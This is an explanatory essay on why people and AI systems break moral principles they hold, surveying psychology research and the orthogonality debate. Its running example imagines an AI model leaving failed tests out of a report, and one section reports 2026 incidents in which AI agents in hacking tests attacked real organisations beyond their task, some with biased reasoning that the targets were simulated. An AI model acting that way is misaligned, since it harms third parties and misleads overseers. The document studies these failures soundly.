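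Across both kinds of task, the correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement was 0.14, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the reasoning tests. Overall, differences in psychopathy account for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. The correlation for reasoning is not statistically significant by the usual standard, since the results section gives a p-value of 0.11, although the abstract describes both correlations as significant. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, so even the small overall correlation may be too high.

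This evidence calls for caution because results varied widely across studies, most samples consisted of students or members of the public, and all the tasks were hypothetical. For the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues also counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the atypical answer, although many moral philosophers would defend it. In a separate analysis of which considerations people find morally relevant, those higher in psychopathy gave somewhat less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17).

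Still, the results count against the popular idea that psychopathic people can't tell right from wrong, but don't show that internalism is false, because none of these tasks measured motivation. Marshall and colleagues mention several explanations for why psychopathic people might answer normally but behave badly, and each places the failure at a different bridging premise. They may have learned which answers society approves of, which would be a failure of possession. They may understand morality and not care, which would be a failure of motivation. Or they may care a little but have too little impulse control to act on it, which would be a failure of priority.

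### Would a superintelligence care about moral truth?

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend, argue about a more ambitious form of internalism. They ask whether a system far more intelligent than any human would be motivated to act on moral truths, supposing that such truths exist and that it could discover them.

One argument, described on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), rests on the premises that moral beliefs motivate those who hold them and that greater intelligence brings more accurate beliefs. If both are true, a superintelligent being might have to have certain goals and be unable to have others. This is an objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal,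 even one as pointless as counting grains of sand. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal.

If Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate, the objection fails. But Bostrom argues that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, stronger standing desires might override them. A system might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or its workings might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

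Bostrom also considers a strong form of the opposing view, on which anyone who fully comprehends the moral facts necessarily has a motive to act on them. Even if this view is true, he says, a system could be superb at planning but lack some other faculty that full comprehension requires. He draws a comparison with Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about all his future suffering except any that falls on a Tuesday. We may think this man irrational, but he can still be excellent at planning.

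Dung reaches a similar conclusion from how internalists treat the amoralist. Strong internalists don't deny that a superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers, state that killing is wrong, and then convert everyone into paperclips. They claim that such a system would not be making sincere moral judgements, but this would not make it any less dangerous.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so a critic can grant it while doubting that intelligent systems with bad goals are likely. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so a system would normally acquire both. Dung replies that this would give the system moral understanding, whereas the thesis is about its goals. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips might understand that it ought to have a different goal and still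 have no motive to change, since changing would mean fewer paperclips. This reply works if the system's final goals are already fixed when it acquires moral understanding. It is less convincing if goals and understanding develop together, as they seem to in children.

Dung adds some evidence from existing systems. In standard reinforcement learning, a developer can train a system to become very good at maximising almost any reward, even a badly chosen one. For example, some systems trained to play video games have gone in circles to collect points indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether equally arbitrary rewards could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need, and whether the argument extends to systems trained in other ways. The second question matters for language models because they learn most of what they know about morality by predicting human writing, before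 reinforcement learning begins.

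## Seeing that the principle applies, and putting it first

If an assistant has some motive to be honest but still leaves the two failed tests out of its report, it may not have recognized that the omission was deceptive, or it may have recognized this but given priority to finishing the task.

The manager receives the same report either way, but the remedies differ. If the assistant doesn't realise that omissions can deceive, a clearer definition and a few examples might be enough. If it realises this but ranks honesty below finishing the task, the definition may only teach it to omit things more carefully.

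One failure can also cause the other. An agent that badly wants to finish a task has a reason not to notice that finishing it involves deceiving someone. If it doesn't notice, it can sincerely say afterwards that it saw nothing wrong.

### Rules need judgement

The principle "do not deceive the people you work for" doesn't specify which acts count as deception, so someone has to judge whether leaving two failed tests out of a report does. A developer could add that deceiving a person includes leaving her with a false belief about anything that would change her decision. This settles whether an omission can be deception, but the assistant still has to judge what the manager will believe after reading the report and which facts would change her decision. She would probably change it over two failures in the code that takes payments, but not over two in the choice of background colours.

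Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that further rules can't remove the need for judgement. If we always needed a rule for applying a rule, we would need another for applying that one, and we would never get to the case itself.

An agent can't make a principle mean whatever it wants, because some cases clearly fall under the principle even if others are open to argument. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but whether it covers roller skates or toy cars is open to argument. Likewise, writing "all forty tests passed" when two failed is deception on any reasonable reading, but whether choosing a flattering chart is deception is open to argument. An agent's interests can most easily influence its verdict in arguable cases like this.

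Words of degree, such as "serious", leave even more room for interpretation. Suppose a rule lets the assistant keep something from the manager only to prevent serious harm. News of the failed tests might upset her, delay the launch or lose the company a customer. An assistant that counts any of these as serious can withhold almost any bad news and still believe it has followed the rule.

If an assistant's mistakes come only from uncertainty about where deception begins, it should sometimes disclose more than it needs to and sometimes less. If nearly all its mistakes make its task easier, uncertainty isn't the whole explanation.

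### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do what their own standards forbid without reproaching themselves. He thought that moral standards restrain people largely because people expect to feel bad if they break them, and that they can prevent the bad feeling by thinking about the act differently. He listed eight ways of doing this. In the table's examples, an imagined human tester has left the two failures out of his report.

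| Device | What the tester might tell himself |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "If we launch on time, nobody loses their job." |
| Euphemistic labelling | "I'm just tidying up the summary." |
| Advantageous comparison | "The last team invented its results." |
| Displacement of responsibility | "She told me to keep it short." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "Three other people will check it before launch." |
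| Disregarding or distorting the consequences | "Nobody uses those functions anyway." |
| Dehumanisation | "The customers are just ticket numbers." |
| Attribution of blame | "If she wanted to know about failures, she should have asked." |

Some of these devices affect whether people see that a principle applies, and others affect whether they put it first. A tester who thinks of the omission as tidying up may no longer see any deception. One who thinks that misleading the manager will save jobs still sees the deception, but ranks saving jobs above honesty.

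There is some experimental evidence that such devices change behaviour. In a 1975 study by Bandura and two colleagues, students set the strength of electric shocks for a group that had supposedly made bad decisions. (Nobody actually received the shocks.) The students chose stronger shocks after overhearing someone describe the group in dehumanising terms, and also when they believed that the group would get the average of several people's choices, so that no single person was responsible.

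Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly correlational. A 2014 meta-analysis by Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel combined 27 samples, totalling nearly 18,000 children and adolescents, and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. This doesn't show that the excuses came first, because a child who has already hit someone has a reason to agree on a questionnaire that some people deserve to be hit.

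### Choosing not to know

An agent can also avoid recognising that a principle applies by staying ignorant of the relevant facts. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). In the basic version of their experiment, one participant chose between two ways to pay herself and an anonymous partner. Option A gave her $6 and the partner $1, and option B gave them $5 each. Of 19 people, 14 chose B, so most were willing to give up a dollar to be fair.

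In another version, the chooser still knew that A would pay her $6 and B would pay her $5, but she didn't know what her partner would get. The partner's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both of them. She could find out by clicking a button, which was free. Of 32 choosers, 14 didn't click. For 16 of the 32, the payments were the same as in the basic version, and 10 of these 16 (63 per cent) took the $6, compared with 26 per cent when everyone could see the partner's payments.

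If people in the basic version had chosen B simply because they wanted their partners to do well, people in the same position here should have clicked. It seems that many people will be fair when they can't avoid seeing that fairness is at stake, but would rather not find out whether it is. Someone who takes the $6 without clicking doesn't know that she is hurting her partner, so she has failed to recognise that the principle applies. But she doesn't know only because she turned down free information, which suggests that she already gave fairness a low priority.

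Some people who don't click may just be inattentive, and later experiments found that fewer people stay ignorant when they have to actively choose ignorance. But the main result has held up well. In a 2023 meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, Vu and colleagues found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when experimenters provided it.

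An assistant could do something similar by skipping a test that it expects to fail, then truthfully reporting that it had found no problems. The manager would have to check which tests it skipped and whether they were the ones most likely to reveal problems.

### Batson's coin flips

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues gave people an easy way to be fair and tested whether they used it honestly. In experiments published in 1997, each participant privately chose which of two tasks to do and which to give to a second participant, who was fictitious. One task offered chances to win raffle tickets, while the other was dull and offered nothing. In the first experiment, 16 of 20 people gave themselves the better task, although only one of the 20 said this was the most moral thing to do.

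In the next experiment, the experimenters supplied a coin and mentioned in the instructions that most people think it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin. Ten of 20 people flipped it. Nine of those ten took the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip. If all ten flippers had followed a fair coin, nine or more would have won the better task only about 1 per cent of the time. If half of them lost the toss, about four out of five losers took the better task anyway.

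Batson called this moral hypocrisy, which means wanting to appear moral, even to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. Participants who flipped the coin rated their way of deciding as more moral than those who didn't flip rated theirs. People who scored higher on measures of moral responsibility were more likely to flip, but among those who flipped, higher scorers were no more likely to give the other person the better task.

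Nobody watched the tosses, so we don't know how the losers ended up with the better task. They might have flipped again, or decided after the toss that heads meant themselves. In a follow-up study, the experimenters labelled the sides of the coin so that people couldn't reinterpret the result, but more than four-fifths of those who flipped still took the better task. A mirror made more difference. Only half of those who flipped in front of a mirror took the better task, compared with about 85 per cent of those who flipped without one. The groups were small, so these figures are imprecise. The mirror gave people no new information about what fairness required, so it probably worked by making it harder for them to ignore a conflict they could already see.

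### The Good Samaritan experiment

An agent with little to gain from breaking a principle may still break it because other things demand its attention. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, staged a modern version of the parable of the Good Samaritan. In the parable, a priest and a Levite walk past a man beaten by robbers, and a Samaritan stops to help. The participants were students at Princeton Theological Seminary, and presumably nearly all of them believed that people should help those in distress.

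In one building, each student received a topic for a short talk, either the parable or jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant then told him that he was already late, that he should go straight over, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On his way to another building to record the talk, he passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. The table below gives the results for 40 students. Its last column is calculated from the published percentages and averages.

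| Condition | Offered help | Students who helped |
|---|---|---|
| Time to spare | 63% | 5 of 8 |
| Go straight over | 45% | 10 of 22 |
| Already late | 10% | 1 of 10 |
| Talk on the parable | 53% | 10 of 19 |
| Talk on jobs | 29% | 6 of 21 |

Hurry had a statistically significant effect and the topic did not. Darley and Batson report that several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the victim.

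The experiment's data are too weak to show that thinking about a principle makes no difference to whether one follows it, though people often cite it for that claim. Students with the parable in mind were 24 percentage points more likely to help. With so few students, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to 54 points, so the parable may have had no effect or a very large one. In a 1975 Bayesian reanalysis, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald argued that the results favoured the view that the parable increases helping.

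The parable may have most affected students who weren't in a hurry. On a 0-to-5 scale of how much they helped, students with time to spare averaged 3.8 if they were going to talk about the parable and 1.7 if they were going to talk about jobs. Among students who were already late, the averages were 1.0 and 0.5. This would make sense if a reminder of the principle helps only when people have time to act on it. But the two unhurried groups had only five and three students, and the interaction between hurry and topic was not significant.

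It is also unclear whether hurry affected recognition or priority. The scale distinguished students who didn't notice that the man might need help from students who noticed and offered none, but the published results combine all 24. In later interviews, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help. Many seem not to have worked this out as they walked past, and Darley and Batson think that time pressure kept some from seeing the scene as an occasion for an ethical decision. Others seemed anxious afterwards, as if they had seen the need and decided not to stop. They had a reason to keep going, since the experimenter was relying on them to arrive. We can't tell from the interviews how many students were in each group, partly because someone who had knowingly walked past a sick man might prefer to say he hadn't realised.

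### One omission, two explanations

Suppose Ruth, a software tester, sincerely believes that she ought to be honest with her manager. She writes that thirty-eight tests passed and leaves out the two that failed. She will get a bonus if the product ships this month. When the manager finds out, Ruth says it never occurred to her that the report was misleading.

Her answer is weak evidence, because she might give it whether or not it was true. We would learn more by finding out what would change her reports. If Ruth didn't see the omission as deceptive, explaining that omissions can deceive should be enough to make her include the failures, even with the bonus still on offer. Her omissions should also have little to do with her own interests, so she would leave failures out of reports on products that earn her nothing and see nothing wrong with a colleague's report that did the same.

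If she saw that the report was deceptive and ranked honesty below the bonus, the explanation should change nothing, because she already knew. Taking away the bonus should make her report the failures, even without her learning anything new about honesty. Signs of concealment would be stronger evidence. For example, she might have included the failures in a first draft and then deleted them, or told a friend she hoped the manager wouldn't ask. If she also judged that honesty was the better course, she acted from weakness of will. Otherwise, she thought the bonus was worth a little deception, and her commitment to honesty was weaker than it sounded.

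The experiments on excuses suggest a mixed case, in which Ruth can recognise deception but tends not to when she would lose something by it. She might condemn the same omission in a colleague's report, and disclose failures herself when no bonus is at stake, but sincerely believe that her own report was fine. This is motivated reasoning, which training can also produce in language models. Explaining that omissions can deceive may not help much, because she will find a reason why this case is different. It might work better to have her decide what the report must include before she knows the results.

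These tests can mislead too. When the manager explains that omissions can deceive, Ruth also learns that the manager is paying attention, and she might start to report failures for fear of being caught. The explanation therefore shouldn't make detection seem more likely. This is difficult with people, who remember the last conversation, but a developer can give copies of one model different explanations while keeping the incentive the same, or vary the incentive while keeping the explanation the same.

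### Two security incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it.

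The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during similar tests. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, and Anthropic's first account suggested that the model believed this. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said, and concluded that the model's reasoning was biased.

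The agents that attacked Hugging Face appear to have recognised the limit and ranked it below their other aims, while Mythos 5 appears not to have recognised that it applied. METR saw no case of an agent deciding that the attack was an intended part of its task, which fits this reading of the Hugging Face agents. But METR's scans for whether agents knew they were doing something unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. So although the report is good evidence that some agents knowingly went beyond their task, it is poor evidence of how many did.

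A simple failure to recognize that the principle applied doesn't explain Mythos 5's behavior very well. When Anthropic made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Ruth does much the same in the mixed case when she judges a colleague's report correctly but her own too kindly. However, the original model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which gave it an honest reason for doubt that the copies presumably lacked.

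In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Its main failure therefore seems to have been not recognising that it lacked permission, although it had made almost no effort to check.

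## How well people's moral judgements predict their conduct

Ruth, the software tester who left two failures out of her report, broke a principle she sincerely held. We can't learn from one case how often this happens, or whether people who care more about honesty behave more honestly. To find out, researchers have to measure both what people think and what they do. Psychologists have been trying to do this since the 1930s, usually by studying attitudes (favourable or unfavourable evaluations of something) and less often by studying moral judgements.

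### How the doubt began

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, and he expected many hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away. Only one of the 251 they visited did. Six months later he wrote to the same places and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that answered, 118 said no.

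LaPiere's comparison couldn't have shown that attitudes don't predict behaviour, though people often cite it as evidence of this. The psychologist Ronald Dillehay objected that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. LaPiere's letter was also about a whole category of people, while the clerk dealt with two particular guests. And since nearly every place served them, there was almost no variation in conduct for attitudes to predict. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere was making a different point, that a questionnaire may not measure a person's real tendency to act.

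A less famous study is closer to Ruth's case. In 1937 Stephen Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating, then let them mark their own tests, which gave them several chances to cheat. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) reports that he found virtually no correlation between the two. By the late 1960s researchers had published at least 45 studies comparing what people said with what they did. The psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed them in 1969 and concluded that the correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. He doubted that people have stable attitudes that guide both their words and their actions.

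### Matching the attitude to the act

In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued that researchers had been pairing measures of attitude and behaviour that didn't correspond. They described a behaviour by its action, target, context and time. In the studies they reviewed, attitudes predicted behaviour strongly only when the two measures corresponded in at least action and target. This became known as the principle of compatibility. Many early studies violated it badly. For example, some researchers measured white participants' general attitudes to African Americans, then recorded whether they would sign a petition about library hours after watching a black person sign it or refuse.

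Suppose we ask Ruth how important honesty is because we want to predict whether she will disclose two failed tests in a written summary for an impatient manager this Friday. Her answer is about honesty in general, but whether she discloses the tests also depends on her bonus, how tired she is, and whether she thinks an omission can deceive.

One way to get a better match is to measure behaviour more broadly, by looking at all her reports over a year. In a 1974 study, Fishbein and Ajzen measured people's attitudes to religion and asked which of 100 religious behaviours they had performed. The attitudes typically predicted any single behaviour poorly, but their correlations with the total number of behaviours performed ranged from 0.61 to 0.71.

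Some made-up numbers show why adding up behaviours helps. Suppose that testers' attitudes to honesty have a correlation of 0.20 with the honesty of any one report, and that the honesty of any two reports by the same tester has a correlation of 0.10. The correlation between attitude and total honesty over k reports is then

r = 0.20√k / √(1 + 0.10(k − 1)).

This gives 0.20 for one report, 0.53 for 20 and 0.61 for 100. Tiredness and forgetfulness affect only some reports, so their effects partly cancel out, while the attitude favours honesty in every report.

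The other way is to narrow the question, for example by asking Ruth how bad it would be to leave failed tests out of Friday's summary. Ajzen and colleagues report Stephen Kraus's comparison of eight studies that varied only how closely the attitude measure matched the behaviour. Attitudes to the specific behaviour had an average correlation of 0.54 with it, compared with 0.13 for general attitudes.

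Neither solution gives the manager quite what she wants. A good prediction of Ruth's record over a year is little help in predicting Friday's report. A tester who is more honest than most of her colleagues also still breaks the principle "do not deceive the people you work for" if she deceives the manager about the one failure that matters. The drawback of the narrow question is that it alerts Ruth to a moral issue she might not notice by herself on Friday.

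Corey's result is also hard to explain by a mismatch between the attitude he measured and the behaviour he observed. He asked students about cheating, observed whether they cheated, and gave them more than one opportunity. A single group of students is limited evidence, but the principle of compatibility doesn't explain every failure of prediction.

### What a correlation tells us about one person

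Kraus's meta-analysis of 88 studies, *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), reports a mean correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and future behaviour, which is higher than Wicker thought typical. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, estimates the correlation at 0.41 for a behaviour of average difficulty that people are under average social pressure to perform. Greater difficulty or pressure weakens the correlation.

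Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so at 0.38, attitudes account for about 14 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The table's last column gives the chance that someone whose attitude is more favourable than the median is also above the median in behaviour, calculated on the assumption that attitudes and behaviour jointly follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

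| Attitude and behaviour compared | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Chance of above-median behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| General attitude, single behaviour | 0.13 | 2% | 54% |
| Average of 88 studies | 0.38 | 14% | 62% |
| Average pressure and difficulty | 0.41 | 17% | 63% |
| Attitude to the specific behaviour | 0.54 | 29% | 68% |

Suppose attitudes predict honesty as well as they predicted the average behaviour in Kraus's studies. If the manager learns that Ruth values honesty more than most testers do, she should raise her estimate of the probability that Ruth is more honest than most from 50 to 62 per cent. That is a poor basis for trusting Ruth with an important report. Information about attitudes is more useful to a company that hires a thousand testers. If it hires only people who value honesty more than the median applicant does, about 620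 of them will be more honest than the median applicant, compared with 500 if it ignores attitudes.

Honesty may well be harder to predict than the average behaviour. Across the 240 studies covered by David Wallace's 1993 dissertation, *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency*, attitudes were better at predicting whether people approached or avoided something than whether they helped or harmed someone. Ajzen and colleagues describe a study of students' attitudes to a proposed compulsory exam. Attitudes had correlations of 0.24 to 0.42 with particular acts of protest among the students whom the exam would affect least, and 0.60 to 0.74 among those it would affect most. Students who stood to suffer from the exam had a selfish reason to act on their opposition, whereas Ruth's bonus gives her a selfish reason to act against her principle, so we can't infer from this study that her attitude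 will predict her conduct better when she has more at stake.

Relying on people's reports of their own behaviour can make the link look too strong. Kraus found higher correlations in studies that did this, as we'd expect, since someone who wants to seem honest will say both that honesty matters and that she is honest.

Unreliable measures, by contrast, lower the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.50, but the attitude measure has a reliability of 0.80 and a single act has a reliability of only 0.20, we should expect to observe 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.20), or 0.20. Kim and Hunter's meta-analysis raised its estimate from 0.47 to 0.79 by correcting for unreliability and for the crude division of some measures into two categories. Eckes and Six's meta-analysis corrected only for unreliability and went from 0.39 to 0.49. The corrected figures are better evidence about whether attitudes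 are related to conduct. But the manager is waiting for a single report, which chance events can affect, so the uncorrected figures are a better guide to how far she can rely on Ruth's attitude.

The manager might do better to ask Ruth what she intends to do. In a 2002 review of earlier meta-analyses, Paschal Sheeran found an overall correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour. People who didn't intend to exercise, use condoms or go for cancer screening rarely did so, but between 26 and 57 per cent of those who did intend to failed to follow through. If the same is true of honesty, the manager can rely more on a tester's statement that he won't report failures than on a promise that he will.

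Intentions also change over time, which is a failure of persistence. In a review of many kinds of behaviour, the correlation between intention and behaviour fell from 0.65 when researchers measured the behaviour within a day to 0.40 when they waited a year or more. Another study asked students twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intention and reported studying correlated at 0.58 among students whose intentions had stayed fairly stable, and at 0.08 among the rest.

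### Moral reasoning and moral identity

Attitudes to exercise or exams need not be moral judgements. The psychologist Augusto Blasi published the classic review of moral reasoning and action in 1980. Most of the studies he reviewed used Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which classifies people by the reasons they give. People at the lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages to social approval and law, and those at the highest stages to general principles.

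About three-quarters of roughly 75 studies in Blasi's review found that people with more advanced moral reasoning behaved better. The support was clearest in comparisons of delinquents with other young people. It was weaker for honesty and altruism, and there was little evidence that people at the highest stages resist social pressure better when they act.

Blasi's review counts the studies with positive results, which doesn't tell us how strongly moral reasoning is related to conduct. The comparisons with delinquents also leave the direction of the relation open, because arrest or life in an institution might change how a young person reasons. And a person's stage of reasoning doesn't determine her principles, since two people at the same stage can disagree about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. So the review is better evidence about whether sophisticated reasoning predicts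 conduct than about whether endorsing a principle does.

Blasi later suggested that people act on their moral judgements when being moral is central to their sense of who they are. Psychologists call this moral identity, and often measure it by asking people how important it is to them to be honest, kind or fair. *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.25). On the same assumption as the table, a person with an above-median moral identity has about a 57 per cent chance of above-median moral behaviour.

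The correlation was larger in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, so even 0.22 may overstate how well moral identity predicts conduct. The correlation was about the same for helping others, avoiding antisocial behaviour and acting ethically. Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological constructs do. The principle of compatibility suggests one reason. A person's sense of herself as moral is about as general as an attitude can be, so it may not predict what she will write in one report.

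### Do ethicists behave better?

If endorsing demanding moral principles made a large difference to conduct, we might expect to see it in professional ethicists, who spend their careers thinking about moral principles. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors outside philosophy at universities in five American states. The professors rated various acts on a scale from very morally bad to very morally good and then described their own behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust also gathered independent evidence on some behaviours by checking state voting records and the American Philosophical Association's membership list, and by sending the professors up to three emails from invented students.

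Each set of figures in the table is for ethicists, other philosophers, and professors outside philosophy, in that order. "Accepted the norm" means respondents rated the act as good or its neglect as bad.

| Issue | Accepted the norm | Conduct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not eating mammals | 60 / 45 / 19% | Ate one at last evening meal: 37 / 33 / 45% | Self-report |
| Being an organ donor | 60 / 56 / 42% | Donor symbol on driving licence: 68 / 65 / 69% | Self-report |
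| Giving blood | 84 / 80 / 72% | Gave in 2008 or 2009, if eligible: 13 / 14 / 10% | Self-report |
| Giving a tenth of income to charity | 89 / 85 / 73% | Average share given, among donors: 3.7 / 2.6 / 3.6% | Self-report |
| Keeping in touch with one's mother | 73 / 74 / 71% | In touch less than once a month: 11 / 12 / 5% | Self-report |
| Voting | 90 / 85 / 89% | Votes per year, all those sent the survey: 1.09 / 1.12 / 1.11 | State records |
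| Answering students' emails | 83 / 83 / 85% | Average replies to three emails: 1.9 / 1.8 / 1.9 | Observation |
| Belonging to one's academic society | 66 / 69 / 65% | On the membership list: 67 / 69% (philosophers only) | Membership list |

Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors and found that ethicists held more demanding views than professors outside philosophy about meat, organ donation, blood donation and charity, but their conduct was much the same. Average scores for good behaviour, out of seven, were 4.4 for ethicists, 4.3 for other philosophers and 4.5 for professors outside philosophy. The researchers also offered half the professors to donate $10 to charity if they completed the survey. The ethicists' response rate was 59 per cent with or without the offer.

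The clearest exception is vegetarianism. Among ethicists, 27 per cent said they ate no mammals, compared with 20 per cent of other philosophers and 13 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust put more trust in the question about the last evening meal, because a specific recent event is harder to misreport than a general habit. Ethicists showed no clear advantage on that question.

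Even that result is compatible with a real link between judgement and conduct. In the whole sample, 27 per cent of those who thought eating mammals was bad had eaten one at their last evening meal, compared with 47 per cent of the others. If these rates held in each group, about 35 per cent of ethicists and 43 per cent of professors outside philosophy would have eaten meat that evening. The actual figures were 37 and 45 per cent. With a correlation this modest, a gap of 41 percentage points in judgement should produce a gap of only about eight points in conduct. The observed gap was that size, though it could be due to chance in samples of this size.

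The answers about honesty are more troubling. Nearly nine in ten professors thought it was bad to answer surveys dishonestly, and only 2 per cent of ethicists admitted having done so in this one. But 44 per cent of the ethicists who weren't on the Philosophical Association's list had claimed to be members, as had 39 per cent of the other philosophers who weren't on it. Schwitzgebel and Rust also counted other suspicious answers, such as when a professor claimed to answer every student's email but had ignored one that Schwitzgebel and Rust sent. Philosophers who gave at least two suspicious answers condemned survey dishonesty more strongly than those who gave fewer. Some of these answers were surely honest mistakes. A few professors explained later that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised.

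Self-report can inflate the link between judgement and conduct. In the email study, professors who thought it worse to ignore students' emails claimed to answer more of them, with a correlation of 0.26. But their moral view had no detectable relation to whether they answered the emails from the invented students. The response rate they claimed correlated at only 0.14 with their actual replies.

People's moral judgements can correlate with their conduct because they come to endorse what they already do, and voting may be an example. The strength of ethicists' views about voting had a correlation of 0.36 with how often they voted, compared with 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors outside philosophy. Yet ethicists voted no more often than other professors. Their voting rates were also no more spread out, as they should have been if reflection had led some ethicists to vote more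 and others to vote less. Schwitzgebel and Rust think the simplest explanation is that ethicists adjust their views to fit their voting habits. Most of the other behaviours don't show this pattern, so it may not be typical. Experiments that change people's judgements are a better way to find out how often judgements affect conduct.

Comparing ethicists with other professors also assumes that the two groups would have behaved alike if the ethicists had not studied ethics. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that ethicists might have started out behaving worse and reasoned their way up to average. Or they might not think about ethics in daily life any more than their colleagues do.

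Most other evidence also suggests that ethicists are not especially virtuous. *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a research overview by Schwitzgebel and Rust, reports that 8.5 per cent of a sample of ethics books were missing from academic libraries, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books, though nobody knows who took them. When Schwitzgebel and Rust asked people at a philosophy conference, only 35 per cent thought that ethicists behave better than other philosophers. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a replication that relied on self-reports from 417 German-speaking professors. On most issues the ethicists again behaved no better, but they condemned meat-eating more and reported eating less meat than the other professors.

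### Hypothetical and real choices

A person's answer to "Is it acceptable?" can differ from her answer to "Would you do it?" even when both questions are hypothetical. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas and answered one question or the other. Their relationship to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. Ruth might likewise judge a deception on its merits but think mostly about whom it would hurt when she imagines carrying it out.

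Real stakes can make the gap larger. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) had people choose between making money for themselves and sparing someone else painful electric shocks. Some made the choice for real and others only imagined it. Those who faced the real choice put their own gain first more often than those who imagined it, although the researchers expected outsiders to predict that people would take more care not to hurt anyone when the pain was real.

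Emotion may be part of the explanation. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* suggests that people face real choices in a "hot" emotional state but think about hypothetical ones in a "cold" state, and that they are bad at predicting how the difference will affect them. The money may also have been easier to disregard when it was imaginary. In a further experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues described the hypothetical situation in more detail, and people's answers moved closer to the real choices. So when we ask Ruth what she would do, we should mention the bonus and the impatient manager.

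In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell offered a different explanation for the gap between words and deeds in LaPiere's results. Refusing guests by letter is easier than refusing them in person, so a moderately prejudiced owner might refuse by letter but accept them at the door. Both responses would be consistent with a single attitude that was strong enough to produce the easy act but not the hard one. By the same reasoning, Ruth might care enough about honesty to promise a full report but not enough to write it.

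A 2004 experiment by Ajzen and two colleagues counts against Campbell's view as a general explanation. They asked people to contribute to a scholarship fund, both hypothetically and with real money. On Campbell's view, those who agreed hypothetically but refused to pay should have had less favourable attitudes than those who agreed both times. Their attitudes were just as favourable, so measuring attitudes more carefully wouldn't have shown in advance who would refuse.

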